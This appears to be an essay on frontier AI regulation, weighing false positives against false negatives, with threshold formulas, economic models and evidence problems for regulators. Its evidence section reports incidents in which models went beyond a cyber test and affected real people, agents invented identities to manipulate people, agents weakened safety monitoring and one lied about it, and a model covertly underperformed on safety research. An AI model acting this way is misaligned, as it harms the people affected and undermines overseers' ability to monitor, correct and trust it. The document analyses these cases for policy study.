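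Other scholars doubt that AI is heading for monopoly, and Judge Mehta found in the Google case that AI companies were competing hard. But entrenchment is also a worry for safety, even without a monopoly. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe an AI system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies might come to use, and that might handle billions of dollars of commerce each day. By then, withdrawing the system would do great damage even if it was unsafe. Mehta faced a milder version of this problem when he let Google keep paying Mozilla, which had come to depend on the money.

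A flaw can also spread from one model to the next. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer using a model with harmful goals to build new models or monitor the developer's security. Anthropic's policy describes a similar case in which AI systems interfere with their successors' training and with the evidence about whether they are safe. A regulator that missed the first flawed model might find the later ones harder to judge.

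The other European premise, that large firms owe special care, applies less well to frontier AI. EU law puts extra duties on dominant firms because competition around them is already weak, which has little to do with whether a model is dangerous. If a developer with 1% of the market releases a model that helps someone start an epidemic, the developer's small market share will not limit how many people die.

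In the US approach, Easterbrook's first filter would dismiss a case against a firm without market power, and in the EU, Article 102 would not apply to such a firm. Ignoring small firms is reasonable in antitrust whether false positives or false negatives are worse, because a small firm does little harm to competition. An AI safety law that copied either approach would miss a small but dangerous developer.

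Size still matters for other reasons. A widely used model exposes more people when it fails, and a large company can more easily afford to comply. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate developers that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year, such as $1 billion. This would cover most companies at the frontier and spare startups, but it would leave out a developer that spent less and had copied or stolen a dangerous technique.

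Rules based on individual models have a similar gap. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, it would almost certainly not have covered OpenAI's o1-mini, although that model beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics.

### The case for fearing false positives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have surgery that may kill them, when refusing it is also risky.

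In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. When x is the probability that it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be about 33%.

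AI may also bring large economic gains, many of them from people trying unplanned uses, which broad rules can discourage. As Ball and Ramakrishnan read it, a 2025 Texas bill could have required an employer to write a risk assessment for advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement.

A mistaken rule may then outlast the reasons for it. Dickinson calls this ossification, which happens when the procedures for changing a regulation become so burdensome that agencies leave outdated rules in place. Rules can become outdated quickly. The threshold in SB 1047, for example, was based on the assumption that the most capable models would be those trained with the most computing power. OpenAI released o1 in the same month that the bill was vetoed, and that model improved its answers by using more computing power after training, when answering questions.

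Rules may also protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. The International Center for Law & Economics noted in 2023 that Altman, whose company was already established, had called for a central AI regulator. Large companies can spread the cost of compliance over more sales, and they have more influence over how lawmakers write the rules. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) develops rules that make AI providers prove they comply, but says they may make it harder for new companies to enter the market.

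The last argument matters most for safety, because it implies that a false positive could make a disaster more likely. Anthropic warns in its policy that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Bostrom adds that a pause could move AI development underground, into the military or to less cooperative countries. Suppose the leading developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and its closest rival has a 5% chance. An order that needlessly stops the leader and puts the rival in front would make a disaster five times as likely. This problem seldom arises in antitrust, because a mistaken order against one monopolist doesn't usually make other firms more likely to monopolize.

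### How far these arguments go

Bostrom's 97% comes from comparing launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. When his model includes the option to wait while safety improves, waiting is often the better choice, sometimes for several years if the initial risk is high. In many cases he prefers to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. A regulator that delayed a dangerous release by a few months could be following this advice.

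A needless delay may also do less harm than the daily death toll suggests. At 170,000 deaths a day, an order that delayed superintelligence by a month would result in about 5 million deaths if superintelligence would have ended all deaths immediately. But stopping one model while several other developers keep working would probably delay superintelligence by much less than a month. Most frontier models aren't superintelligent, though some may speed up medical research.

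The calculation also counts only people alive now, so it gives no weight to the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent from existing. One commenter on the LessWrong version of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that it assumed away almost every moral and practical problem. The reply conceded that counting only living people may not be the correct view, but defended it as part of a broader one. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom calls the push for faster development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

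Lawmakers can only partly reduce the other drawbacks. They can give a rule an expiry date or let an agency update it, although an agency without enough experts may update it badly. They can exempt small companies to protect competition, as Anthropic suggests in its policy when it asks regulators to spare small companies unnecessary work. But every exemption makes it easier to miss a small developer that is dangerous.

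The argument about less careful rivals applies mainly to orders against a single company, because a national law can bind all domestic rivals at once. Rivals abroad would remain a problem. Anthropic still sees a role for governments. It wants third parties to oversee every relevant frontier developer and countries to harmonize their rules. The argument is not specific to false positives, because stopping a dangerous developer could equally help a worse one. Every developer also has an interest in presenting itself as more careful than its rivals.

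### The case for fearing false negatives

False negatives are especially worrying where several protections fail together. People who aren't a developer's customers cannot punish it by buying elsewhere, and courts cannot collect more than the developer owns. Competition then gives the developer a reason to spend time and money on things other than safety.

According to Trout, this is partly because a developer pays the full cost of a safety discovery in advance, but its competitors can often copy the result. Each company therefore has a reason to leave the work to others. He does not think this affects all safety research, since companies invest heavily in making models more reliable because customers pay for reliability.

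Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026 is direct evidence of competitive pressure. The old version committed the company to keeping the risks from its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. The new one turned some of these commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. Firstpost quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

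The change was limited. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic still promises some protections regardless of what others do, including safeguards against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also says in the policy that it has not yet faced a situation in which pausing alone would make the world less safe. The six-week delay that Amodei announced in November 2026, as CyberScoop reported, was also voluntary. Competition has therefore limited what at least one developer will promise in advance, but it has not stopped developers from taking precautions.

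Some of the harms would also be permanent. Regulators can lift an order, but they cannot bring back people who died in an epidemic or recover a model's files once thousands of people have copied them. Bostrom can answer that deaths from delayed cures are also permanent. That is a fair objection to a long halt to all AI development, but a much weaker one to an order for better security, which would delay few cures.

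Dickinson raises a different objection, that people have always panicked about new technology. He traces a cycle of wonder, fear and regulation from the printing press through novels, comic books, radio and video games to ChatGPT. This history is a good reason to distrust predictions of disaster that rest on little evidence. But most of his examples concern what people might read, hear or watch, so they are a poor guide to how often fears come true for technologies that could help people build weapons.

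Bostrom warns that safety measures can fail in ways that make later ones harder. If governments impose a pause too early and nothing happens, the public may refuse to support one when it is needed. Badly designed rules may produce "safety theater", in which companies fill in forms instead of reducing risks. These are good arguments for acting selectively, but they do not show that a regulator should ignore a danger for which it has strong evidence.

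Even some critics of regulation make an exception for the worst cases. Broughel criticizes "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rulemaking, in which governments adopt solutions before they understand the problem. But he accepts that risks to humanity's survival will probably need special and perhaps more aggressive measures.

### Which premises carry over?

The answer depends more on who would be hurt than on whether a premise is American or European.

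| Premise | If customers bear most of the harm | If outsiders suffer a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Missed dangers correct themselves (US) | Mostly holds | Fails, and competition may add to the danger |
| Good and bad conduct look alike (US) | Holds for what models can do | Holds for what models can do, but hardly for poor security |
| Another regulator is watching (US) | Holds in fields such as medicine | Fails at US federal level; elsewhere it depends on the regulator's powers |
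| Money can repair the harm (US) | Mostly holds | Fails once losses exceed what the company and its insurers can pay |
| The decision-maker lacks expertise (US) | Depends on the agency | Depends on the agency |
| Early harm becomes entrenched (EU) | Disputed, because AI companies still compete hard | Holds where people come to depend on a model or its flaws spread |
| Large firms owe special care (EU) | Holds in part, because their failures reach more people | Fails as a test of danger, because small developers can also cause disasters |

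The American fear of false positives therefore makes sense for many ordinary product faults, and the European fear of false negatives makes sense for some catastrophic risks. The argument that restraining a developer needlessly could increase the danger has no close counterpart in either system. It depends on how careful the developer's rivals are and how quickly they could overtake it, and people who follow the industry closely disagree about both. They also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, so two people could accept every entry in the table and still decide differently about the same release if one put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 100,000.

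## How likely must danger be before a regulator should act?

The threshold probability is the probability of danger above which intervening has a lower expected loss than not intervening. It depends on how large a loss each kind of error causes.

Let p be the probability that a release is dangerous, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. A regulator that intervenes is wrong only if the release is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. A regulator that does not intervene is wrong only if the release is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Intervening is therefore cheaper when

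p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold for acting depends only on how harmful a false positive is relative to a false negative. If a false positive does three times as much harm, as in the patent example, the regulator should act only when it is at least 75% sure of danger. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, which is close to the standard that EU courts apply to mergers. If a false negative does 99 times as much harm, a 1% chance of danger is enough.

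*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same formula to donated kidneys, which doctors can offer to patients in the usual order or outside it. In its main results, wrongly taking a kidney out of the usual order counts as half as bad as wrongly keeping it there. A kidney therefore stays in that order only if it is at least two-thirds likely to belong there.

The formula can also be used to infer from a decision how a regulator weighs the two errors, even though officials may prefer not to quantify either one. A regulator that allows a release it considers 5% likely to be dangerous is acting as if a false negative is less than 19 times as bad as a false positive.

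### What a test can change

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, a base rate of 5%. A test flags 80% of the dangerous models (40) and 20% of the safe ones (190). A flagged model therefore has a 40 in 230 chance of being dangerous, or 17.4%. Of the 770 models that pass, 10 are dangerous, or 1.3%.

The first figure is low, even though the test catches four-fifths of dangerous models, because safe models are much more common. Even a modest rate of false alarms among them produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

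If a false negative does nine times as much harm as a false positive, the threshold is 10%, and the regulator should stop the models that the test flags and allow the rest. At a threshold of 1% it should stop every model, even those that pass, and at 50% it should allow every model, even those that the test flags. The test is useless at those two thresholds because its result would not change the decision.

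Even a useful test may not be worth running. Suppose stopping a safe model causes a loss of 1 and allowing a dangerous one causes a loss of 9. The average loss per model is then 0.45 if the regulator allows every model, 0.95 if it stops every model, and 0.28 if it follows the test. If running the test costs more than 0.17 per model, the difference between 0.45 and 0.28, the regulator would do better to skip it and allow every model.

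Easterbrook argued for leniency towards tying partly because he thought it rarely caused harm. For frontier AI, there is no long record of dangerous releases from which to calculate how often releases cause harm.

### Each measure has its own threshold

A regulator usually has milder options than halting a release. Suppose one is to order a short delay for extra safety work, which costs 0.1 if the model is safe and averts half the harm if it is dangerous. With the same test and costs of 1 and 9, the expected costs are as follows, with the lowest in each row in bold.

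| What the regulator knows | Probability of danger | Allow | Delay | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model passed the test | 1.3% | **0.12** | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Nobody has tested the model | 5% | 0.45 | **0.32** | 0.95 |
| The test flagged the model | 17.4% | 1.57 | 0.87 | **0.83** |

For an untested model, a delay is better than doing nothing, but a halt would carry about twice the expected loss of doing nothing. A needless delay causes a loss of 0.1 and failing to delay a dangerous model causes a loss of 4.5, so the formula gives a threshold for delay of only about a 2% probability of danger. Moving from a delay to a halt adds a loss of 0.9 if the model is safe and averts another 4.5 if it is dangerous, so a halt is better than a delay only above about 17%.

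But a low-cost measure does not always have a low threshold. A reporting rule that costs 0.001 but averts only a thousandth of the harm has a threshold of 10%, the same as the halt. Its threshold is lower only if it improves the regulator's later decisions. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this case for requiring developers to register large systems, which would help the government monitor the industry at little cost. It accepts that rules against deploying a model need a careful comparison of costs and benefits.

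Interventions can also create new dangers. Kaivanto gives the example of CFCs, the refrigerants that governments phased out to protect the ozone layer. The replacements did much less damage to the ozone layer, or none, but they contributed to global warming. Some also cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries.

Side effects like these increase the losses from intervening, whether or not the original danger was real. Suppose halting one developer lets a less careful rival take the lead, which adds 2 to the losses from any halt. Halting a safe model then causes a loss of 3 instead of 1, and halting a dangerous one reduces losses by only 7 instead of 9. The probability of danger needed to justify a halt rises from 10% to 30%.

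### Red, amber and green

Most evidence is less clear-cut than a pass or a flag. In Kaivanto's signal-detection model, the regulator has a danger score for each developer and needs to choose a cutoff. He expresses the best cutoff as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a given score is for a dangerous developer than for a safe one. The regulator should intervene when this ratio is higher than

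[P(safe) / P(dangerous)] × [(C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FN − C_TP)]

Here C_TN is the cost of leaving a safe developer alone, and C_TP is the cost of stopping a dangerous one. Both are zero in the simpler formula.

In the invented example, the required ratio is 19 × 1/9, or about 2.1. The regulator should therefore act on a flag, which is four times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, but not on a pass, which is only a quarter as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one. This rule is equivalent to the 10% threshold, but is stated in terms of how strong the evidence must be.

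Kaivanto divides the possible ratios into three ranges. In the red range, false negatives have a much higher expected loss than false positives. The required ratio is then so low that almost any score would justify intervening, and the regulator should act without waiting for better science. In the green range, false positives have a much higher expected loss, so almost no score would justify intervening and the regulator should give approval at once. In the amber range between them, the evidence could still change the decision, and Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring.

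Better evidence widens the amber range. Suppose the required ratio is 1 in 100. With weak evidence (d′ = 1), the best cutoff restrains more than 99.99% of safe developers, so the regulator might as well restrain everyone. With strong evidence (d′ = 3), the best cutoff restrains about half of safe developers and misses about 1 in 800 dangerous ones.

If the evidence is worthless, or people do not trust it, the amber range disappears. Someone who thinks false negatives have even a slightly higher expected cost than false positives will want to restrain every developer, and someone who thinks the opposite will want to restrain none. Kaivanto expects this to polarize the debate over AI, even among people who are all trying to minimize expected cost.

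He also uses the model to explain regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, for a limited time and on a limited scale. Because the trial is small, neither error can do much harm, so the decision stays in the amber range while the regulator learns more.

However, Kaivanto does not think sandboxes suit foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build chatbots and many other products. To estimate the four costs, a regulator has to know what people will do with the product. It can find this out for a program that reads medical scans, but a foundation model has an open-ended range of uses. Some people will misuse it by accident, and criminals will misuse it deliberately, some of them in combination with other tools. He concludes that nobody can credibly identify all the possible interventions and the costs of getting each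 one wrong.

This objection is serious for an exact threshold but less so for a rough one, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the costs. Suppose a regulator thinks a false negative costs 99 times as much as a false positive, and the true figure could be half or double that. The threshold then lies between about 0.5% and 2%, and a release that is 10% likely to be dangerous is well above it either way. But estimates of the ratio for frontier AI differ by far more than a factor of two. Kaivanto expects interest groups to fight over every number, even for products with a narrow use.

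### Precaution as a decision rule

The red range gives a definite meaning to the weak precautionary principle, whose best-known version is in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under this principle, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. The principle sets no threshold for acting, and because it covers only cost-effective measures, the regulator must still compare costs. Kaivanto would still require any measure in the red range to do more good than harm overall.

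Stronger versions of the precautionary principle do not mention the costs of precaution. The Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed in 1998, calls for precaution against any threat of harm to health or the environment. A still stronger version would ban a risky activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. This sets the probability threshold for action at zero, which makes sense only if a false negative is infinitely costly or a false positive costs nothing.

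In 2019 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued that speculative concerns should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI. Kaivanto calls this a mirror image of the strongest precautionary principle. Before the first disaster, any concern about one is speculative to some degree, so a regulator following this rule could not act in time, however bad the disaster might be.

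### The value of waiting to learn

In the threshold formula, each decision is final, but a regulator may know more next year. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to build on wilderness when society might later learn how much it was worth. Construction is permanent, but a society that waits can still build later. Keeping this choice open has value, which economists call option value. Anyone deciding whether to build should subtract that value from the benefits of building.

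In 2000, Christian Gollier and two co-authors extended this reasoning to actions that permanently increase future risk, such as emissions. They found that greater scientific uncertainty can justify tighter limits at first, to leave more options later. For harmful substances that build up with consumption, though, this holds only under certain assumptions about people's attitudes to risk or about the risks themselves.

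The same reasoning can also favour deployment. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime. If harms show up only when people use a system, a delay postpones both the benefits and knowledge of the harms.

In a simplified version of Gans's two-period model, with the costs from the earlier example, a safe AI model brings a benefit of 1 in each period and a dangerous one does net harm of 9. If the regulator learns nothing between the periods, the threshold for acting is a 10% chance of danger, as before.

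Now suppose the first period of use reveals whether the model is dangerous, and the regulator can then withdraw it. A safe model brings a benefit of 2 over the two periods, while a dangerous one still does harm of 9, because it is withdrawn before the second. The regulator should allow the release unless the probability of danger is above 2/11, or about 18%.

Suppose instead that nobody can undo a release, but that laboratory research will reveal by the second period whether the model is dangerous, even if nobody uses it. Waiting forgoes a benefit of 1 if the model is safe and averts harm of 18 if it is dangerous. The threshold falls to 1/19, or about 5%.

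Gans finds that a partial release can be best if a release is permanent and only use reveals the danger. With these costs and a 10% probability of danger, the regulator should allow half of full use in the first period.

Gans mainly considers harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity. Many of these appear only when many people use AI, and governments can respond afterwards. His argument is much weaker for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the first clear sign of danger might be an attack. How a company releases a model also matters. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because the model ran on computers it controlled, but a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

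### Economic models of AI regulation

The best-known economic model in favour of going slowly is in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In the model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. If it does, some industries will be unable to switch back, and the damage they do will grow with the technology's abilities. People learn about the danger simply as time passes, because each year without a disaster is evidence that none will come.

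In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the industries using the new technology then cannot stop using it. The damage in each industry is one to five times what it produces. On these assumptions, society should take about 40 years to fully adopt a technology that adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years to adopt one that adds 1.8 points.

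In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because it would do more damage if it went wrong. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little of their total value. When they assume that the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that these results depend heavily on their assumptions. They count benefits as output for a household that lives forever, so a delay reduces output but kills no one. In Bostrom's calculation, people die while they wait for better medicine, which is a large part of why he is more willing to take risks. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns just as quickly whether or not anyone uses the technology. They accept that some experimenting might be worthwhile if early use taught people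 how to use the technology safely.

The model supports regulation in general more clearly than it supports any particular speed of adoption. Companies bear only part of the damage from a disaster, so they adopt the technology too early. A government could correct this with a different tax for each industry. If that is impractical, keeping the technology out of the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen would still help.

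Taxes work less well if developers and regulators disagree about the danger. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that developers are more optimistic than the regulator, which cannot tell how optimistic each one is. A tax on harm will not deter a developer that does not expect to cause it. The regulator could instead charge for expected harm in advance, but it would have to adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs, and to pay less, developers would pretend to be more worried than they are.

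They find that the best policy has two stages. If the regulator is fairly sure that the expected harm is small, it allows a full release. Otherwise it allows only a trial with a limited number of users, then approves or withdraws the model depending on the results. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of a Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a developer choosing to do something similar. If nobody can undo a release, the regulator simply compares the expected benefit with the expected harm.

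This is a good argument for trials, with two limits. First, Guerreiro and his co-authors judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so they do not show that the regulator is right to be more worried than the developer. If the developer is right, the same policy produces false positives. Second, trials mainly reveal common harms. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that after 520 harmless answers, the odds that a model does harm once in 1,000 answers rather than once in 2,000 fall by only about a quarter.

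Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, assume less about what companies know. They recommend that the regulator cap how much a technology can grow in each period and raise the cap faster or slower as evidence comes in. Going slower than the cap does no harm, because the company can still stop if bad news arrives. Of the policies they consider, this one gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company learns privately. The regulator still needs its own starting probability that the technology is harmful.

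*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models AI development when nobody knows how productive safety research will be, observes that any rule for pacing AI fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain. For example, a regulator can limit the risk developers take or set a date for them to finish, but whichever it fixes, the other remains uncertain.

### When nobody knows the probability

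Someone has to supply the probability used in all these calculations. Acemoglu and Lensman started with AI experts' median estimate of existential risk in a survey, about 10%, and doubled it to allow for less severe disasters. That is reasonable for an illustration, but a company could fairly object if a regulator halted its model on that basis.

Lianos argues in *Synthetic futures and competition law* that expected cost is a poor guide when regulators have no basis for estimating the odds of the possible outcomes, or may not even know all the outcomes. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, Lianos adds, tends to underestimate rare, very damaging events in complex systems, where one failure can set off others. The article therefore favours giving more weight to evidence of serious and irreversible harm, accepting more false positives to avoid false negatives, and acting in steps so that regulators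 can learn as they go. The article is about harm to competition from AI and other new technologies, but regulators know at least as little about the odds of a catastrophe.

Some methods for choosing a policy don't use probabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) considers 13 ways AI technology might turn out and looks for the fixed division of computing power whose worst regret across them is smallest. A policy's regret is how much worse it does in a given situation than the best policy for that situation.

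In the invented example, a regulator using this method would halt the model, because halting has the lowest worst-case regret. That regret is 1, if the model is safe, compared with 4.5 for delaying a dangerous model and 9 for allowing one. But the regulator would still halt the model if everyone agreed that the chance of danger was one in a million. The method therefore makes sense only if every situation on the list is a serious possibility, and deciding that requires some judgment of how likely each one is.

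Comparing expected costs also works poorly when probabilities are tiny. If a disaster would do a million times as much harm as a needless halt, the threshold for acting is a probability of about one in a million. Nobody can tell whether an event that has never happened has a chance of one in a million or one in a billion. Anyone who can describe a terrible enough disaster could then justify almost any restriction, or justify removing every restriction by guessing that the delayed model had a one in a million chance of preventing some other disaster.

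The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related criticism of strong precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that regulating and not regulating both carry risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids both. In his view, people think the rule gives clear advice only because they notice some risks and overlook others. He still supported a narrower precautionary principle for potential catastrophes whose probability is hard to estimate, with attention to what the precautions cost.

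Another response is to ignore any risk below a fixed probability. This excludes the most far-fetched arguments, but small risks add up. A regulator that ignores risks below 1 in 10,000 would allow 1,000 releases that each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a disaster. Together, those releases would have almost a 5% chance of causing at least one. Kaivanto also objects that a cutoff should depend on the costs of error and the quality of the evidence, as well as probability.

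A regulator can often act without settling on a single probability of danger by checking whether the best choice changes across the range of serious estimates. In the invented example, a delay is best if the probability is between about 2% and 17%. If informed people's estimates run from 3% to 15%, the regulator can order the delay without deciding who is right. If they run from 0.001% to 20%, each of the three choices is best somewhere in the range, and the regulator needs better evidence about the particular model.

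## How well can a regulator tell a safe developer from an unsafe one?

Antitrust authorities mostly study things that have already happened. In the Google search case, Judge Mehta could read the contracts, add up the payments and follow Google's market share over eleven years. Firms do hide evidence, and Mehta criticized Google in 2024 for failing to preserve employees' chat messages. But authorities can question a firm's managers and compel it to hand over documents.

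A regulator of frontier AI often has to judge the risk of harm that hasn't happened yet. Complaints and lawsuits give it some evidence about ordinary faults. For catastrophes, it has no past cases and depends on indirect signs: the developer's plans and reports, tests, smaller incidents, warnings from staff and the opinions of outside reviewers. Developers produce or control most of this evidence.

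### Frameworks and risk reports

A safety framework is a developer's plan for what it will do as its models become more dangerous, and a risk report explains how dangerous the developer thinks its current models are. A framework alone is weak evidence of how safe a developer is. A careless developer can copy a good framework, which could lead to a false negative, while a careful developer that has written little down may look negligent, which could lead to a false positive.

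Risk reports contain more, but they can make an honest developer look worse than a secretive one. Anthropic's second report, from August 2026, raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had overlooked for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A competitor that had the same gap but never looked for it would have had nothing to disclose.

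A report can also reach the right conclusion for poor reasons. Anthropic's February report found a very low risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that the company had inferred too much from a small internal survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A regulator deciding before the release would not have known how the model performed in public use.

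### Tests

Capability tests measure what a model can do, and behaviour tests measure what it tends to do. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out the most it can do. Officials who mistake the result for a measure of how the released product behaves may then restrict a model that is safe with its safeguards on.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5 show how hard such results are to interpret. The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately gave the model internet access, and the cyber safeguards that protect Fable 5 were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) notes that agents in these tests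 invented human identities to manipulate people. Safeguards might have blocked some of this, but their absence does not explain why the model went beyond its task.

Tests can miss a danger because they come too late. Outside testers have usually received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development, such as one involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it sends its own staff into AI companies, but a test of a finished model can't prevent something that happened during training.

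A model may also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested, and researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Antitrust has no real equivalent, because a firm may destroy documents when investigators arrive but can't change the prices it charged last year. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

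OpenAI found a related problem in its GPT-6 Astra model, which did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. In matched coding tasks reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as improving AI's capabilities. An earlier model had shown almost no gap, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. A model that quietly did poor work on a test for dangerous abilities would look safer than it was, though OpenAI's study did not cover such tests.

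The finding could also cause a false alarm. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI says that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. The concern is that the model hid its reluctance. A regulator that looked only at the scores could not tell a model with ethical doubts from one that was working against its developer.

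### Incidents and warnings from staff

Incidents are harder to dismiss than tests because something has gone wrong. But the number a developer reports depends on how hard it looks. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did. In August, while gathering material for METR, it found that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used its Claude model to review the 9.2 million flagged by that scan. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that it found no further cases as serious.

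Suppose one developer has four incidents and finds and reports them all, while another has 40 but finds and reports only two. A regulator that ranked developers by reported incidents would restrain the safer one and give developers a reason to search less thoroughly.

People can disagree about what an incident means, too. Anthropic's four incidents occurred in tests that were supposed to have no internet access, but someone had configured them wrongly. According to a criticism by Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told Congress that the hacking was best understood as a result of this misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later withdrew the claim. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents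 to a security failure and to two problems with the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Correcting the test settings would be enough if the misconfiguration were the full explanation, but if the models were also at fault, the regulator would have to ask how the company trains them.

Even when an incident is clear, the regulator may hear of it late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases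 of agents misbehaving by mid-October, most of them from May or June. A regulator with a week to decide on a release could not use a report that arrived three months later.

Some of this delay occurs before the developer knows, and some after. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case. According to Moody, OpenAI seems to have known many months before the public did that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on tasks. A legal duty to report would shorten only the delay after the developer knows.

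The cause of an incident isn't always clear, either. On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported that one agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the agents might simply have been too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation. A regulator that halted the models on this evidence might be overreacting to clumsy software, but if it waited for an explanation, it might be ignoring an early sign of something worse.

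Staff can warn a regulator earlier, sometimes before a release, but they can be wrong. An employee who sees one rushed test may not know that another team repeated it properly, and a dismissed employee may exaggerate. Those who know the most also have much to lose by speaking out. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to agree not to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company apologized and dropped the condition. A lack of complaints may therefore mean that staff are satisfied or that they are afraid to speak.

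### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

An outside reviewer can compare these kinds of evidence and tell the public how far to trust them. The most informative example so far is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October. It assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low.

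Anthropic first argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. It then argued that the misalignment it knew about would do little expected harm, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment across a model's behaviour was very unlikely. Finally, it relied on safeguards such as monitoring to catch much of what remained. If these parts of the argument are independent, a mistake in one need not matter much.

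METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because it thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. Reassurance based on limited capability weakens as models become more capable. A regulator that accepted "low risk" in July and applied it to a model released the following spring would be relying on a limit that the new model might have passed.

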